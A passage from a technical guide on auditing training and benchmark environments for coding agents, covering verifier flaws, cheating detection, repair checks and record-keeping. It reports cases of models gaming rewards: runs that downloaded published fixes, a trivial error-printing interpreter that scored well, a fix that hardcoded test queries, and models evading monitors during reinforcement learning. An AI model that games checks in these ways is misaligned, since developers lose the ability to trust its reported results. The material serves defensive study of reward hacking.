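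Zarov and colleagues found that 53 of 225 runs ended with exactly the same score in an environment where agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. An interpreter that printed an error for every input earned that score, which was three-quarters of the best honest score.

A short success should be compared with other successes on the same task, because it is normal for a success to be shorter than a failure. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that, in tests of three open models, the median failed run was 1.6 to 2.0 times as long as the median successful one. For example, a success in three commands is suspicious when other successes take forty.

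Training software often hides tasks that every run passes or every run fails. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), for example, describes a filter that drops groups of runs with identical outcomes. The developer should log these groups before dropping them, since they come from many of the tasks most worth checking.

The Terminal-Bench repairs show how hard it is to interpret repeated failure. Before repair, 13 of the 28 tasks had pass rates of 15% or less, averaged over the agents tested. Afterward, five of the 13 rose above 50%, including one that went from 5% to 80%, but six stayed below 20%. Some tasks were evidently both broken and hard. A repair can also lower a pass rate that was too high. One task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because its old verifier had accepted wrong results after a failed build left it with no correct answer to compare them with.

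Before training starts, Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times. An auditing agent then receives the instruction, the tests, the reference fix and the complete record of all four attempts. It works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt, and compares its judgments with the rewards to find likely false passes and false fails. A developer can apply the same procedure to a sample of runs during training.

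### Auditing throughout a run

Zarov and colleagues audited their environments throughout training, examining 10,000 to 100,000 runs every one to three days. Software searched for impossible events (such as two final results in one run), crashes, traces of known shortcuts and clusters of identical scores. The researchers also reconstructed the work submitted in the three best runs in each environment and checked what it did. They confirmed each finding in the original logs before changing anything.

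Over the whole run they made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The most widespread fault, feedback that revealed part of the answer, affected 60 environments. Scoring errors, wrong references and impossible tasks affected 34. Among the public sets, R2E-Gym contained problems with empty statements, which the basic check cannot catch, and TMax-15K lacked reference programs for 982 of its tasks.

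When one route to the answer was closed, models often found another way to cheat. After the researchers removed later versions of the code from one task set's history, 24 of 66 runs downloaded the published fix instead. Those runs received an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. A repaired task therefore needs another audit once the model has had time to adapt.

The audits also had to look for honest work that received no reward. If an environment gives crashed runs a reward of 0, and runs crash more often when the model tests its work thoroughly, training will discourage testing. Safeguards can cause the same problem, and 23 environments needed fixes because they had blocked honest work or hidden its results.

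*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open model for command-line work, describes three layers of protection against cheating. Before a run, the developers remove existing solutions and hidden test data from the environment. During the run, software restricts network access and blocks attempts to retrieve such material. The agent receives an explanation so that it can continue in a permitted way. After the run, fixed rules and a model judge check for cheating that got through. The developers exclude confirmed cases from training and use them to improve the first two layers.

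They also determine why a run failed before the run affects the model. If the model made a mistake, they use the failure as a training signal. If the environment was at fault, they mask the failure, and if the verifier was at fault, they do not use the run.

When a run cheats, Xiaomi changes the run's reward to 0 and recalculates the advantages of the whole group. Training then makes the cheating less likely, whereas excluding the run would only prevent training from reinforcing it. Suppose 4 of 16 runs pass, and one of the four copied a published fix. Xiaomi calculates the advantage as the reward minus the group's average, so the run that copied the fix starts with 1 − 4/16 = +0.75. After the correction, its advantage is 0 − 3/16 ≈ −0.19.

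This correction discourages cheating more strongly, but it penalises honest work when the verdict is wrong. It may also favour forms of cheating that the auditor misses. Rajan cites two studies in which models evaded monitors during reinforcement learning. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of runs throughout Xiaomi's training, though this figure excludes any cheating the audit missed. Grading by agents, which included ranking successful solutions by quality, cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model.

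### Checking a repair

A repair can introduce a new flaw, so it needs its own check. The usual repair for a false pass is an additional test, which should satisfy

T(e₁) = 1 and T(e⁻) = 0,

where T is the new test's verdict, e₁ is again the reference solution's final state, and e⁻ is the wrong result that the old tests accepted.

Models often fail to write such tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write them for 11 software tasks and ran each test on its task's reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a verdict, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. Six faulty tests that were examined more closely contained ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

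Removing the tests that failed on the reference fix did not ensure that the remaining tests would reject the wrong fix. A model judge read the remaining tests and predicted which ones would. Running the tests could settle 42 of its positive verdicts, and 16 of those (38%) were wrong. In all 16 cases, the new test accepted both the reference fix and the wrong one, so adding it would have changed nothing. In an earlier trial that relied on the judge alone, the judge rated the repairs as working for 7 of 8 exploitable tasks, but execution confirmed only one.

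When Rajan checked both conditions by running the tests, 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith trajectories had a test that met both.

Two errors in Rajan's software show how the check can fail. In several trials, the model wrote tests against a file of wrong fixes. A later experiment had overwritten that file, so 19 of the 20 fixes the tests targeted were no longer the ones that had passed. In the other error, a script applied only the parts of a code change that fitted and ran the tests on the incomplete result. Neither error produced a warning. A repair check should stop if a change does not apply in full, and it should count a test that crashes or does not run as a failure.

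A test that meets both conditions can still be too narrow or too strict, so the builder should run it on other saved results for the same task, both right and wrong.

The first condition also works only if the reference solution is correct. In the log task with the miscounted INFO message, a test with the right counts would reject the reference report, so the builder would discard the test. If a new test rejects the reference for a reason that the instruction supports, someone should examine the reference before discarding the test.

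### Repairing tasks by hand

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent a total of 404 hours on the work, or about 33 minutes per benchmark task. If most of that time went to the 200 tasks flagged in the last round of audits, those tasks took about two hours each. Many other repairs were simpler. On 223 tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, for instance to run only the relevant tests.

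If an instruction left out behaviour that the hidden tests required, the engineers added it to the instruction. They did not change hidden tests to match an instruction, and if the tests were at fault, they generally discarded the task. Rerunning the reference fix could not test an edited instruction, so a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, wrote a solution from the edited text alone. The edit went into the release only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

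Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. They argue that adding the test's expectations to the instruction gives away part of the solution, whereas *SWE-Bench Pro V2* argues that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. For training tasks, the builder can choose case by case. It makes sense to state an arbitrary detail, such as a file name, in the instruction, and to relax a test that accepts only one of several reasonable designs.

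Many tests were still weak after the 404 hours of work. Rajan had a model attack 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark and found that 23 accepted a wrong fix. One of these fixes was just a table of the 16 queries that appeared in the tests. The engineers had not written new tests, and one of the two final audits relied on failed runs, which rarely reveal false passes.

### Keeping, repairing or dropping a task

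A single quality score is a poor basis for this decision. To choose tasks for repair, Rajan calculated

Q = 0.35V + 0.30(1 − H) + 0.20F + 0.15D,

where V measures how well the verifier separates good changes from bad ones, H is the share of attacks that pass, F is the agreement between a model judge and execution, and D measures how much models can learn from the task. Tasks above 0.70 were fit to keep, those below 0.40 were candidates for dropping, and the rest needed repair. In the trial that relied on the judge alone, 10 of 11 tasks rose above 0.70 after repair, even though execution confirmed only one repair. A sum also lets good marks hide a serious fault. If V, F and D are all 1, a task on which 90% of attacks succeed still scores 0.73.

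AMD's *Validate tasks in AgentKernelArena* (2026) describes a scheme without this weakness, for tasks about speeding up programs on graphics processors. An agent applies ten checks to each task. If any check fails, the task needs fixing. A warning, for example about a correctness test that looks too weak, is acceptable only with a justification.

The following rules apply the same principle to generated tasks.

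| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Closer reading does not support the suspected flaw | Keep the task unchanged |
| The instruction omits or misstates a requirement | Repair it, then try a solver that sees only the new text |
| The fault is in code that many tasks share | Repair it once, then repeat the basic check on all of those tasks |
| The verifier is wrong, and similar tasks are scarce | Repair it and test it on saved right and wrong results |
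| The verifier is wrong, and similar tasks are plentiful | Drop the task and generate another |
| Reviewers cannot agree on what the instruction requires | Drop the task, unless a rewrite settles the question |

If the model is already exploiting a task, the developer should suspend the task immediately and decide later what to do with it, because every further run can reinforce the shortcut.

A flag alone is not enough to drop a task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks. More than half of these had been wrongly flagged for giving away the solution in the instruction.

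Replacing a faulty task is usually cheaper than repairing it by hand. At $60 an hour, 33 minutes of an engineer's time costs about $33, nearly 200 times the 17 cents that Cheng and colleagues spent on a finished task. But dropping every faulty task can make a set easier. Of the 28 tasks that needed repair in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 19 were hard, 7 were medium and 2 were easy. Builders should therefore replace faulty tasks with newly generated ones of the same kind and difficulty, and repair any they can't easily replace.

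### What to record

Others can check a decision only if they can see the evidence and repeat the runs behind it. For each suspected flaw, the engineers on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* recorded whether the claim held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the file and line that settled it. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases, a public list of changes and a digest for each task. A digest is a short code calculated from the task's files that changes if any file changes. It would have exposed the overwritten file in Rajan's experiment.

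A record for the log task might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 2 replaces version 1; digests of both |
| Evidence | Careful runs fail only the check on the counts; links to three trajectories |
| Fault | The reference script counts an INFO message that contains the word ERROR, and the stored counts include it |
| Change | The script now reads the severity field; new stored counts; instruction unchanged |
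| Basic check | Reference solution earns 1 in ten out of ten runs; do-nothing run earns 0.25, from the check that the log is unaltered |
| Saved results, scored again | Careful report rises from 0.75 to 1; careless report falls from 1 to 0.75 |
| Decision | Repaired; names of the reviewer and any models used; date |
| Training affected | Steps 400 to 900 used version 1 |

The last entry matters because repairing a task does not undo what the model has already learned from it. If the model later uses a shortcut, the developer can see which training steps might have taught it and whether an earlier copy of the model is free of it.

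The builder should also record how tasks were sampled for the audit, which tasks the reviewers found sound, and which tasks the builder dropped and why. Readers can count the flaws found from a list of repairs, but they cannot calculate a flaw rate without knowing how many tasks the reviewers read.
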